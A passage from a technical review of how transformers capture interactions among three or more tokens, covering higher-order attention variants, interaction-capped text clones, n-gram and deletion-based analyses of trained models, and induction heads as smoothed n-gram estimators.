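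$$\Delta = (B^{k}_{ij} + B^{k}_{ji})\,(x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j')$$

All other terms cancel, so the interaction between $x_i$ and $x_j$ is the same whatever the other inputs are. The table also shows products that no single unit computes. For example, if one unit computes $(a+b)^2$ with an output weight of 1/4 and another computes $(a-b)^2$ with an output weight of −1/4, the $a^2$ and $b^2$ terms cancel in $B$, leaving only $ab$.

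These inputs are coordinates of the residual stream, not tokens. To interpret a large entry in $B$ as an interaction between two tokens, we also need to know which tokens attention has written into the two coordinates, and this changes with the text because attention weights do. Stacking layers also makes the tables harder to use, because one bilinear layer produces products of two inputs, and a second applied to its output produces products of up to four.

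### Scoring three tokens at once

The same kind of multiplication can go inside attention. Sanford and colleagues define third-order attention, which gives each token a second key and a second value and computes a score for every triple:

$$s_{ijk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_l q_{il}\, k_{jl}\, k'_{kl}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j,k} \alpha_{ijk}\,(v_j \odot v'_k)$$

The index $l$ runs over the $d$ coordinates of the vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Softmax now runs over all pairs $(j,k)$, so the weights $\alpha_{ijk}$ for a given $i$ sum to one. One such head with dimension 5 solves Match3. The cosine of a sum of three angles expands into four triple products of sines and cosines, which take one dimension each, and the blank token takes the fifth.

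Third-order attention requires much more computation than ordinary attention. For 1,000 tokens, ordinary attention computes a million scores per head, while third-order attention computes a billion. Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026) note in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* that the computation for ordinary attention already grows with the square of the sequence length, which is a bottleneck for long texts. Sanford and colleagues intended third-order attention mainly as a theoretical device.

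Roy and colleagues use the same formula, which they call 2-simplicial attention and trace to 2019 work by Clift and others. To reduce the computation, they limit each token to a window of 512 first keys and 32 second keys. A layer then takes about $6n \times 512 \times 32$ operations for $n$ tokens, compared with $2n^2$ for ordinary attention, and the two counts are equal at about 49,000 tokens. Because of the window, the layer never scores a token together with two others that are both more than 32 tokens back.

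Roy and colleagues also prove that a head of dimension 7 can solve Match3 with a different score, built from 3 × 3 determinants. Unlike the triple product, a determinant does not change when the same rotation acts on all three vectors, so it is compatible with rotary position encoding. But the theorem assumes that the head can score every triple in the sequence, while their efficient implementation scores only triples within windows and uses the simpler triple product.

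Strassen attention, from Kozachinskiy and colleagues, replaces the triple product with a sum of three ordinary dot products, one for each pair within the triple:

$$s_{ijk} = \frac{f_i \cdot g_j + g_j \cdot h_k + h_k \cdot f_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $f$, $g$ and $h$ are three different linear functions of a token's vector. Such a score can detect triples even though no term involves all three tokens. For example, $-(x_i + x_j + x_k - M)^2$ is highest when the three numbers sum to $M$, but its expansion has no term with more than two of them. The important difference from ordinary attention is that the softmax selects the two other tokens jointly.

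The pairwise form also saves time. The exponential of the score is a product of three factors, each of which depends on only two positions, so matrix multiplication can compute the sum. Fast matrix multiplication algorithms reduce the time to below $n^3$, with memory on the order of $n^2$. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that one Strassen layer of constant size can solve Match3, function composition and the task about acquaintances.

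Models of molecular structure take another route and store a vector $z_{ij}$ for every pair of tokens. Triangle multiplication updates each pair through all possible third tokens:

$$z_{ij} \;\leftarrow\; z_{ij} + \sum_k (W_a z_{ik}) \odot (W_b z_{jk})$$

Triangle multiplication suits geometry because the distances from $i$ to $k$ and from $j$ to $k$ limit the distance from $i$ to $j$. It needs no softmax, but its computation still grows with the cube of the input length. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Boltz-1, a structure predictor that also uses the computationally heavier triangle attention, takes over 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a single input of 2,048 tokens, which is far shorter than the texts many language models read.

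Higher-order modular attention, introduced by Amiraslani and Gao (2026) in *Beyond Pairwise Attention*, scores triples of tokens alongside ordinary attention and merges the two outputs with a small feed-forward network. The method divides the sequence into $T$ overlapping blocks of length $\ell$ and scores triples only within a window of $w$ tokens. Ignoring a factor for head size, the amount of computation is on the order of $T\ell^2 + T\ell w^2$, which grows linearly with the length of the text if the block and window sizes stay fixed.

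### Coupling the decisions to attend

Kim and Park (2026), in *Boltzmann Attention*, leave the scores pairwise and change how the scores become weights. For each current token $i$, every visible position $j$ gets a switch $s_j$, which is +1 for "attend" and −1 for "ignore". The probability of a setting of all the switches is

$$P_i(s) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_j h_{ij}\, s_j + \sum_{j<k} J_{jk}\, s_j s_k\Big)$$

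where $h_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention score and $J_{jk}$ is a learned coupling. This has the form of a Potts model with two types, applied to attention decisions instead of tokens. The weight on a position is the probability that its switch is on, rescaled so that the weights sum to one.

Suppose two positions each have an on/off switch, with scores of 1 and 0. Without a coupling between them, the second switch is on with probability 50%. A coupling of 1 raises this to 79%, because the first switch is probably on and the two tend to agree. In ordinary softmax attention, a higher score for one token can only take weight away from the others.

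Kim and Park motivate the couplings by suggesting that attending to a subject may make its verb more relevant. But $J_{jk}$ depends only on the two positions and is the same for every text, so it cannot link subjects to verbs when their positions vary. Exact computation also requires summing over all $2^n$ settings of the switches, which limited the experiments to 16 tokens. Kim and Park propose using quantum hardware to get around this limit, but have tested the idea only in simulation, on sequences of up to eight tokens.

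Cukier (2026), in *Enhancing Attention with Higher-Order Attention*, starts from information theory. The information that a sequence carries about a token $Y$ is a sum of conditional terms:

$$I(X_1, \dots, X_{T-1};\, Y) = \sum_t I(X_t;\, Y \mid X_1, \dots, X_{t-1})$$

Cukier takes the last token as $Y$ and replaces the full set of conditioning tokens with one key at a time. This leads to attention weights for a key $x_s$ given two queries, $x_t$ and $x_T$:

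$$p(k_s \mid q_t, q_T) = \text{softmax}_s\big(x_s^{\top} W (x_t + x_T)\big)$$

The score is the sum of two pairwise scores, $x_s^{\top} W x_t$ and $x_s^{\top} W x_T$, so the two queries do not interact in it. Multiplying two rows of ordinary attention weights, both computed with the same $W$, entry by entry and rescaling the products to sum to one gives the same weights. The score therefore does not detect three-way relations, even though it was derived from conditional mutual information.

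Another of Cukier's variants multiplies a score for two neighbouring keys by a single number computed from the query. The result depends on three tokens, but the query can only sharpen, flatten or reverse one fixed ranking of neighbouring pairs, so two queries cannot favour unrelated pairs.

### Where the gains appear

| Variant | Cost for $n$ tokens | Tested on | Result | Language modelling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
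| Third-order attention (Sanford and colleagues) | $n^3$ | Match3, by proof | One head of dimension 5 is enough | No |
| 2-simplicial attention (Roy and colleagues) | $n \times 512 \times 32$, with windows | Mathematics, coding, reasoning and logic | Better than similar-sized standard models trained on as many tokens | Yes |
| Strassen attention (Kozachinskiy and colleagues) | Below $n^3$ | Match3 and three composition tasks | Much more accurate than one standard layer | No |
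| Triangle multiplication (Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues) | $n^3$ | Structures of proteins and other molecules | Same accuracy as with triangle attention, for 34% less training | No |
| Higher-order modular attention (Amiraslani and Gao) | Proportional to $n$, with fixed blocks and windows | Match3, parity and proteins | 99.3% on Match3 with six numbers, against 83.0% | No |
| Boltzmann attention (Kim and Park) | $2^n$ | Characters of Shakespeare and bracket matching | 1.1% lower perplexity; 2.9 points more accurate on brackets | Only at toy scale |
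| Two-query attention (Cukier) | $n^3$ if computed directly | Nothing | None | No |

The Match3 result for higher-order modular attention doesn't confirm the lower bound, because the bound concerns long sequences and Amiraslani and Gao used only six or eight numbers. A single ordinary transformer layer could copy six numbers to one position, where its feed-forward part could check every triple. Their pairwise model had no feed-forward part to do this. The triple scores still seem responsible for the improvement, because accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 99.0% when Amiraslani and Gao replaced the merging network with a simple sum.

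On parity tasks, which ask whether an odd number of certain bits are 1, pairwise attention learned to combine three bits but failed on five, even with 12 layers. The new method learned five with one layer. These models lacked ordinary feed-forward layers, so the comparison is weak evidence about complete transformers. The protein experiments used complete models, and the best pairwise model needed up to 52 times as many parameters to match the new method at predicting local structure. The gap shrank in the largest models, and the two methods differed little in predicting how brightly mutated proteins glow.

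For molecular structures, a transformer without pair vectors did worse than a model with triangle multiplication after the same training time. This supports storing information about pairs, but not necessarily any particular way of scoring triples. Adding triangle attention, a more elaborate mechanism, did not measurably improve a model that already used triangle multiplication.

Only two of the variants have results on text. Roy and colleagues' results are more relevant because they trained language models. They found that loss falls faster with model size for 2-simplicial models than for standard ones. The models they compared had similar numbers of parameters and the same number of training tokens, but did not use the same amount of computation. A 2-simplicial layer uses more computation than an ordinary one at contexts shorter than about 49,000 tokens. Better scores on mathematics and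 coding do not establish that the models use three-way relations between tokens, because extra computation could help in other ways.

Kim and Park's language models had one layer and one head, and read at most 14 characters at a time. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell from 5.63 to 5.57 with 12 characters, a reduction of about 0.016 bits per character. It did not improve with four characters.

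The improvement on bracket matching is larger but harder to interpret. Kim and Park argue that the right target for one closing bracket depends on which opening brackets the other closing brackets have already taken. But their couplings link positions within one current token's attention pattern, not the choices made at different closing brackets. When they removed the feed-forward layer, the advantage at 16 tokens grew from 2.9 to 4.5 points, so the layer had been making up for part of what softmax attention lacked. Kim and Park also tried couplings among three switches at a time, which improved bracket matching on the longer sequences but not the predictions of Shakespeare.

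## How many tokens interact in the predictions of trained models

All the tokens a softmax head can attend to interact to some degree, because their scores share one denominator. A count of interacting tokens in a trained model would therefore include all of them, so it is more informative to measure how much of the model's predictions depends on interactions of each order.

### Text with a cap on interactions

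Rende and colleagues made artificial copies of a text collection, which they call clones. Each clone keeps interactions between tokens only up to a chosen order. To make one, they fit a model to the real text, with the order of its interactions capped by design, and then sample text from it.

The capped model is a stack of factored attention layers. A single layer captures only pairwise links, so Rende and colleagues add more layers and square every number between one layer and the next. Suppose that each token is a single number $x_j$ and that the model has to predict a hidden token at position $i$. With two layers, the output is

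$$y_i = \sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}\,x_j + \sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}\Big(\sum_k A^{(1)}_{jk}\,x_k\Big)^2$$

The first sum is there because a skip connection carries the tokens past the first layer unchanged. Multiplying out the square in the second part gives

$$\sum_{k,l}\Big(\sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}A^{(1)}_{jk}A^{(1)}_{jl}\Big)\,x_k x_l$$

Each term contains two visible tokens, which makes three with the hidden one. This is enough for the two-coin example. If the first layer adds the coins, each written as +1 or −1, the square of their sum is 4 when they match and 0 when they differ.

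Each additional layer adds another squaring, which doubles the largest number of visible tokens in a product. With $n$ layers, the interaction order is at most $2^{n-1}+1$, or 2, 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33 for one to six layers. Even within this limit, a two-layer model cannot give every triple of positions its own value, because the coefficient of $x_k x_l$ comes from two matrices.

### A test on data with known interactions

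Rende and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data from a known distribution, whose interactions all link four tokens. The data consisted of 25,600 sequences of 20 tokens, with ten types of token. One factored layer reached the lowest loss possible for a model of order two, and two layers reached the lowest loss possible for order three. Three layers, which can represent interactions among up to five tokens, recovered the full distribution.

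The three-layer model also learned the orders one after another. Its loss levelled off at the best value for order two, then at the best value for order three, before falling to the optimum. The last layer's weights changed first, then the middle layer's, then the first layer's.

The two-layer formula explains why the last layer learns first. If $A^{(1)}$ is zero, the squared part is zero, and small changes to $A^{(1)}$ have no first-order effect on it. Only the last layer can learn at that point, and it learns pairwise links through the skip connection. If the data has correlations among three tokens, first-layer weights that start slightly above zero generally grow, but at a rate proportional to their size, so they take longer to affect the predictions. On Gaussian data they shrink back to zero.

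### Clones of children's stories

Rende and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as their real text. They fitted models with two, four and six factored layers, which nominally cap the number of interacting tokens at 3, 9 and 33. Loss on unseen stories fell with each increase in depth.

Sampling from these masked models is difficult because their predictions for different gaps may not fit any single joint distribution. Rende and colleagues therefore scored each text by summing the logits of its actual tokens. They started with 620 real excerpts of 128 tokens and made 20 passes through each, repeatedly hiding a token, drawing a replacement from the model, and using the score to decide whether to accept it. The resulting texts are only roughly grammatical; the four-layer model produced the sentence "One day, Lily smelled and nice."

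The score keeps the three-token limit, because adding terms that each involve at most three tokens cannot create a term that involves four. But it overstates how strongly tokens interact. In a pairwise model, for example, it counts each interaction twice, once for each token.

The main experiment trained an ordinary four-layer transformer, similar to BERT, on the original stories and measured its loss on the clones during training. For about the first 6,000 steps, the loss was nearly the same on all the clones. On the order-3 clone, the loss changed little after 10,000 steps, and on the order-9 clone it stopped improving at about 30,000. The loss was still falling at 100,000 steps on the order-33 clone and on a clone sampled from a BERT-style model without a cap. A small left-to-right model behaved similarly, and its loss on the low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps.

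What the transformer learned after step 30,000 did not help it on text without interactions among more than nine tokens. This suggests that it was learning such interactions, but the clones' general resemblance to real stories could also explain the result. Deeper factored models fit the stories better, so their clones are more like real stories overall, and a transformer trained on real stories should keep improving for longer on text that resembles them.

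Rende and colleagues consider sampling the biggest limitation of their method. They cannot rule out leftover correlations in the clones, although clones made with 20 and 70 passes gave very similar losses. Because sampling started from real stories, these correlations could include the high-order interactions that the cap was supposed to remove. The caps of 3, 9 and 33 are also not exact, because the models fitted to TinyStories normalize their internal numbers to keep training stable, which involves dividing by a quantity that depends on the tokens.

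### Short sequences come first

Researchers have found a similar order of learning by counting n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that the predictions of four language models approached plain token frequencies early in training, then moved away from them.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, extended this to token pairs. They studied copies of the Pythia models, left-to-right transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved throughout training. They generated one set of texts that matched only the single-token frequencies of the training data, and another, from an order-1 Markov chain, that also matched the frequencies of adjacent pairs. The models' loss on both sets reached a low between training steps 64 and 256, earlier for single tokens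 than for pairs, and then rose until about step 1,024.

The loss then fell again. By this stage the models predicted later tokens in each artificial text better than earlier ones, so they were probably inferring the text's simple statistics from the preceding tokens, which is known as in-context learning. A low loss on simple text can therefore have two causes, depending on the stage of training.

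N-gram length and interaction order are different measures. A five-token sequence may contain only pairwise links, while an order-3 clone can link three tokens scattered across 128 positions. Belrose and colleagues prove that n-gram frequencies correspond exactly to the statistical moments of token sequences, but their proof also counts n-grams with gaps, such as "the … dog". They left these out of their experiments because including them would have needed too much memory.

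A larger study, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), supports the same sequence of learning. It compared 1,418 model versions with n-grams of one to five words. The correlation with single-word frequencies peaked first, then with pairs, and so on up to five-word sequences. Larger models moved further away from the short n-grams later in training. The pattern also appeared in Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that do not use standard attention, so attention cannot be its only cause.

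Michaelov and colleagues also found that a word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context together explain up to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities that models give to words. Much of that variance comes from the large gap between common and rare words, and a measure can capture this gap without distinguishing between two plausible continuations. The high percentage therefore doesn't show that the models' predictions are almost entirely simple. The test words also came from isolated sentences, where dependences between sentences cannot appear.

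The reason models learn short sequences first is less clear. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, points out that models may learn frequent patterns first. The effects of length and frequency are hard to separate, because any pair of tokens within a triple occurs at least as often as the triple does. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and found that the models learned its most abstract global statistics first and more local dependences later. This does not contradict the clone experiments, because a global pattern can involve few tokens. But it suggests that models need not always progress from local patterns to global ones.

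### How far n-gram rules reproduce a trained model

Even if models come to rely less on short n-grams, they may still behave much like a mixture of them. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested this with a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories. Each rule in the study takes up to seven preceding tokens and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. It then finds all matching passages in the training data and predicts the next token from what followed them. For example, the transformer predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", and so did a rule that matched a full stop, any one token, and then "loved to".

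There are 378 such rules. For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same top token. The table gives the percentage of predictions where they agreed, on about 22,000 tokens from unseen stories.

| Tokens of context | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all rules | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
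| Best rule that keeps only the most recent tokens, without gaps | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| One fixed rule: longest match in the training data | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |

On Wikipedia, with a larger model, the best rules agreed with the transformer 68% of the time.

The high figures are partly due to luck, because Nguyen chose each rule from hundreds of candidates with the transformer's answer already known, and some rule will often agree by chance. The fixed rule has no such advantage and agrees only 57% of the time. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because nothing in them predicts which rule will fit next. Which rule fits could itself depend on many tokens. The best-rule figure was also still rising at seven tokens, so the experiment does not show how much context the transformer uses.

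### Deleting sets of tokens

Besides matching a model's predictions with n-grams, we can hide some words of a text and record how the output changes. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" credit for making the review positive, although neither word is positive alone.

Suppose a sentiment classifier produces these (made-up) logits for "positive":

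| | "fails" visible | "fails" hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "never" visible | 3 | −1 |
| "never" hidden | −3 | 1 |

Let $s_i$ be +1 if word $i$ is visible and −1 if it is hidden. The four logits then equal $s_{\text{never}} + 2\,s_{\text{never}}\,s_{\text{fails}}$. The coefficient of 2 on the product is a quarter of the interaction measure $\Delta$, which is 8 here. "Fails" has no term of its own, because its effect averages out to zero. For $n$ words, the general form is

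$$f(s) = \sum_{T} F(T) \prod_{i \in T} s_i$$

with one coefficient $F(T)$ for every set of words $T$. This is a Fourier transform for on/off variables.

A text of 100 words has $2^{100}$ subsets of words, so nobody can compute all the coefficients directly. SPEX relies on most of the coefficients being close to zero.

1. It chooses deletion patterns that add the coefficients up in groups, so that many groups contain at most one large coefficient.
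2. It repeats the deletions with certain extra words switched between visible and hidden. This flips the sign of $F(T)$ whenever an odd number of the switched words belong to $T$.
3. The pattern of sign flips identifies the words in $T$, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.

In the main experiments, this took about 28,000 model calls for texts of 37 to 92 words and 43,000 for texts of 1,000 to 2,000 words.

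### Which orders deletion finds

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with methods that consider every set no larger than a fixed size. The table gives the share of the variation in the model's output that each method explained when random parts of the input were missing. A dash means the method was too slow to run.

| Task | Inputs | Single inputs | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to fours | SPEX |
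|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| Questions across several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

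In very short reviews, single words and pairs of words account for almost all of the sentiment classifier's behavior. Question answering depends much more on combinations of words, as expected when an answer requires putting facts together. A pair here means two input words, which corresponds to order three in the clone experiments because they also count the predicted token.

Kang and colleagues set SPEX to search for sets of up to about five words. Most of the sets it found contained fewer than five, but because of that limit, this is not evidence that larger sets are rare. The 29% of variation that SPEX leaves unexplained in the longest reviews could come from larger sets or from many small effects.

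One of the four-word interactions came from a modified trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered it incorrectly 92% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

Studies of newer models also find that few interactions matter. They use a related definition of interaction, based on whether all or any of a set of words are visible. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced the output for every possible deletion of words. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found most interactions near zero on 20 randomly chosen inputs per setting. *Cross-LLM Consistency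 in Inference* (2026) also found most interactions near zero in models including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and gives conditions under which theory predicts this. One condition is that the model has no interactions above some order, so the theory cannot show that high-order interactions are absent.

### Do large interactions contain smaller ones?

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that when a set has one of the largest coefficients, the smaller sets made by removing one member usually do too. This was true in more than 80% of cases, for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. A stricter test, which requires every subset to be among the sets with the largest coefficients, gave lower rates that declined as more sets were included.

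ProxySPEX uses this pattern to reduce the number of model calls. It fits decision trees to the outputs from random deletions, then extracts the coefficients from the trees. A tree splits on one word at a time, so it easily builds larger sets from smaller ones. For about 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 calls, while Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with roughly 1,300 to 5,300. Using about 200 coefficients was as accurate as using all of them. The trees did worse in simulations where large sets had no important subsets.

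The finding depends partly on how the Fourier transform represents interactions. Suppose the output is 8 if three particular words are all visible and 0 otherwise. No single word or pair has any effect without the rest, yet the formula is

$$f = 1 + s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_1s_2 + s_1s_3 + s_2s_3 + s_1s_2s_3$$

Every subset has a coefficient as large as that of the triple. So if models mostly respond to whether whole groups of words are present, we should expect high-order coefficients to be accompanied by large coefficients on their subsets. But the result is evidence against relations like the one between the two coins, where the product of all the variables has a large coefficient and the smaller subsets do not.

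### What deletion can and cannot show

If hiding a word changes the output, the model was using that word, which a correlation with n-grams cannot establish. But a random pattern in these experiments hides half the words on average, so the figures in the table above mostly describe how models respond to badly damaged text. BERT-style models are trained on text with hidden tokens, though far fewer at a time, and a well-trained one estimates the probability of a token given only the visible ones. Ordinary left-to-right models have no comparable training, and their response to a placeholder may have little to do with how they process intact sentences.

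Hiding a word also tests only one alternative to it, but testing for conditional dependence requires trying other words too. In the sentence about the chicken, hiding "tired" only makes "it" ambiguous.

The size of an interaction also depends on how it is defined. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) illustrates this with the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$. For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, its value is 5, of which 1 comes from $x_1$ alone and 4 from the two inputs together. One common method, which applies a single-input score twice, attributes only 2 to the combination and 1 to $x_2$ alone, even though $x_2$ has no effect without $x_1$. The paper proposes a method that correctly separates individual and joint effects and also measures how one token changes another's contribution, but it covers only pairs.

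Even a correctly measured interaction may not mean that the words combine to mean something new. In the news articles, "referee" barely raised the probability of "goal" once other words had made the topic nearly certain. If "league" is such a word, deleting words would reveal a strong interaction between "referee" and "league", because each makes the other redundant as a clue to the topic. In "keep … at bay", by contrast, the words form a phrase with a meaning they lack separately. Both cases produce a nonzero coefficient for a set of words, so the coefficient alone does not distinguish a phrase from a shared topic.

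## How two layers of attention condition on several earlier tokens

Deleting words can show that a model combines them, but not how. The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current context and predicts what followed them. Among small attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in those with at least two layers.

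### Finding what followed last time

Suppose a tokenizer splits the surname "Dursley" into "Durs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared once in a text. When "Durs" appears again, the model should predict "ley". A first-layer head can't look this up, because its key for the earlier "ley" contains only that token and its position, not the "Durs" before it. A skip-trigram could help only if the model had learned in training that "ley" often follows "Durs".

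With two layers, the model can find the answer in the text itself.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of "ley" now holds both "ley" and "Durs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token and its keys from the copied ones. The current "Durs" therefore gets a high score with the position of the earlier "ley".
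3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "ley".

If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

In the crucial step, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition, the first layer changes the second layer's keys. It can also change the second layer's queries or values. In small two-layer models, however, composition seemed mainly to build induction heads, and most other heads still behaved like skip-trigram heads.

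To test this explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave a model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence. The eigenvalues of the heads' matrices also fit the explanation, showing that the QK circuits favoured identical tokens and the OV circuits copied them.

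### Estimating probabilities from the text itself

Matching one token is often not enough, because a common word like "the" has many continuations. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some two-layer models also develop a head that attends further back than the previous token, presumably so that induction heads can match a longer context.

Researchers study longer contexts with order-$k$ Markov chains, random sequences in which the next token depends only on the last $k$. Every training sequence comes from a new chain with its own probabilities. A model therefore can't memorize them and has to estimate them from the sequence it is reading. The simplest method is to count. For a text of length $T$, the estimated probability that token $m$ comes next is

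$$\hat p(m) = \frac{\text{number of times the last } k \text{ tokens occurred earlier and } m \text{ followed}}{\text{number of times the last } k \text{ tokens occurred earlier}}$$

An induction head that attends equally to every exact match, and to nothing else, computes this fraction. Its attention weights sum to one, so each match gets a weight of one divided by the number of matches.

Counting works badly when matches are rare. With five types of token and $k = 2$, there are 25 possible contexts, and each occurs two or three times on average in a text of 64 tokens. With $k = 5$, there are 3,125 contexts, so most never occur. If a context has occurred only once, counting assigns a probability of 100% to the token that followed it, and the loss is infinite if any other token comes next.

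### Matches add in the score and multiply in the weight

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an induction head can avoid this problem by giving some weight to partial matches. The construction has $k$ heads in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer heads attend by position alone, and head $r$ copies the token $r$ places back. Each position $j$ then holds its own token $x_j$ and the $k$ tokens before it.

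The second-layer head compares those $k$ tokens with the last $k$ tokens of the text, one place at a time. Each match in place $r$ adds a learned amount $\beta_r$ to the score:

$$s_j = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r \,[\,x_{j-r} = x_{T-r+1}\,]$$

The bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Softmax exponentiates the score, which turns the sum into a product:

$$e^{s_j} = \prod_{r \,:\, \text{match}} e^{\beta_r}$$

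The head then copies each attended token $x_j$ in proportion to its weight, so the model's prediction is

$$p(m) = \frac{\sum_{j \,:\, x_j = m} e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $j$ runs over all positions that have $k$ tokens before them.

For a small example, take the text A A B A B with $k = 2$, and let each match multiply the weight by 4, which means $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \log 4$. The current context is A B. Three positions have two tokens before them:

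| Position | Two tokens before it | Matches with A B | Weight before normalizing | Token at the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A A | First token only | 4 | B |
| 4 | A B | Both | 16 | A |
| 5 | B A | None | 1 | B |

The weights sum to 21, so A gets a probability of 16/21, or 76%, and B gets 5/21. Exact counting would give A a probability of 100% from a single observation.

### A soft "and"

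The score adds up separate comparisons, each between one token from the current context and one from an earlier context, so it has no term for "both tokens match". But the weight for two matches is 16, whereas adding the effects of single matches would give only $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$. The extra 9 is the interaction measure $\Delta$ applied to the unnormalized weight, $16 - 4 - 4 + 1 = 9$. The exponential therefore makes a sum of pairwise comparisons behave like a soft "and", with the largest weight when all the conditions hold.

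How closely this resembles a strict "and" depends on how much each match multiplies a position's attention weight and on how many positions are half matches, which match only one of the two tokens. In a long text of random tokens with five equally common types, every 25 positions contain on average 1 full match, 8 half matches and 16 non-matches. If each match multiplies the weight by 4, the full matches get a total weight of 16, the half matches 32 and the non-matches 16. Full matches therefore get only a quarter of the attention, although each one gets 16 times as much as a non-match. For full matches to get 90%, each match would have to multiply the weight by about 74.

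The same arithmetic explains why partial matches make the estimate smoother. Since $4 = 1 + 3$, the weight of a full match splits into

$$4^2 = (1+3)^2 = 1 + 3 + 3 + 9$$

The 1 counts the position regardless of its context, each 3 counts a match in one place, and the 9 counts a match in both. Collecting these parts across positions turns the prediction into a mixture of three estimates. For A A B A B, they are:

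| Tokens that must match | Share of the mixture | Estimated probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/21 | 1/3 |
| One, in either place | 9/21 | 2/3 |
| Both | 9/21 | 1 |

Language models that predate neural networks used similar mixtures. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, for example, combines the counts for contexts of every length up to $k$ in fixed shares. D'Angelo and colleagues point out that the transformer's shares instead depend on how often each kind of match occurs in the text. If the full context has never occurred, its share is zero, and the estimate uses only the shorter contexts without needing a special rule. They also point out that the transformer counts matches with gaps, such as when the older of two tokens matches but the newer one does not.

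### What the start marker adds

Many models place a beginning-of-sequence token before every text. In the construction of D'Angelo and colleagues, the matching head gives this token the same score in every context, and the token's value spreads probability equally over the vocabulary. If its exponentiated score is $e^{\kappa}$ and the vocabulary has $V$ types, the token adds $e^{\kappa}/V$ to the numerator for every possible next token and $e^{\kappa}$ to the denominator.

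In the example, a start token with weight 4 would add 2 each for A and B, lowering the probability of A from 16/21 (about 76%) to 18/25 (72%). This is equivalent to adding a few imaginary observations of every continuation, which matter less as real matches accumulate.

This gives the head a second way to avoid overconfidence. If each match multiplies the weight by a very large factor, partial matches count for almost nothing, but the start token can still keep up with the full matches if its score is high enough. The prediction then becomes

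$$p(m) = \frac{\text{count}(m) + \alpha}{\text{total count} + \alpha V}$$

where the counts include only full matches and $\alpha$ is set by the score of the start token. With one full match followed by A, two types of token and $\alpha = 1$, this gives A a probability of 2/3.

### What trained models learned

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer models on two kinds of order-2 chain, both with five types of token. In the first kind, the probabilities for each two-token context are drawn independently, so other contexts provide no evidence about them. The best possible predictor then adds 1 to each count, as in the formula above with $\alpha = 1$. In the second kind, contexts that end in the same token tend to have similar continuations, so partial matches are informative.

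When contexts were independent and there was no start token, a constructed model with very large attention scores predicted poorly on short texts because it counted only exact matches. The trained models did much better and came close to the best possible predictor by spreading attention over partial matches. Partial matches carry no information about the current context in these chains, but they keep the model from being too confident, much as imaginary observations do.

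Each partial match should count for less in a longer text, because longer texts contain many more of them. D'Angelo and colleagues derive a formula for the factor per match at which partial matches together count, on average, as one imaginary observation of each continuation. For these chains, the formula gives a factor of about 8 after 64 tokens and about 83 after 1,000.

When the models had a start token, they attended to it and to the full matches, and largely ignored partial matches. Their predictions were again nearly optimal.

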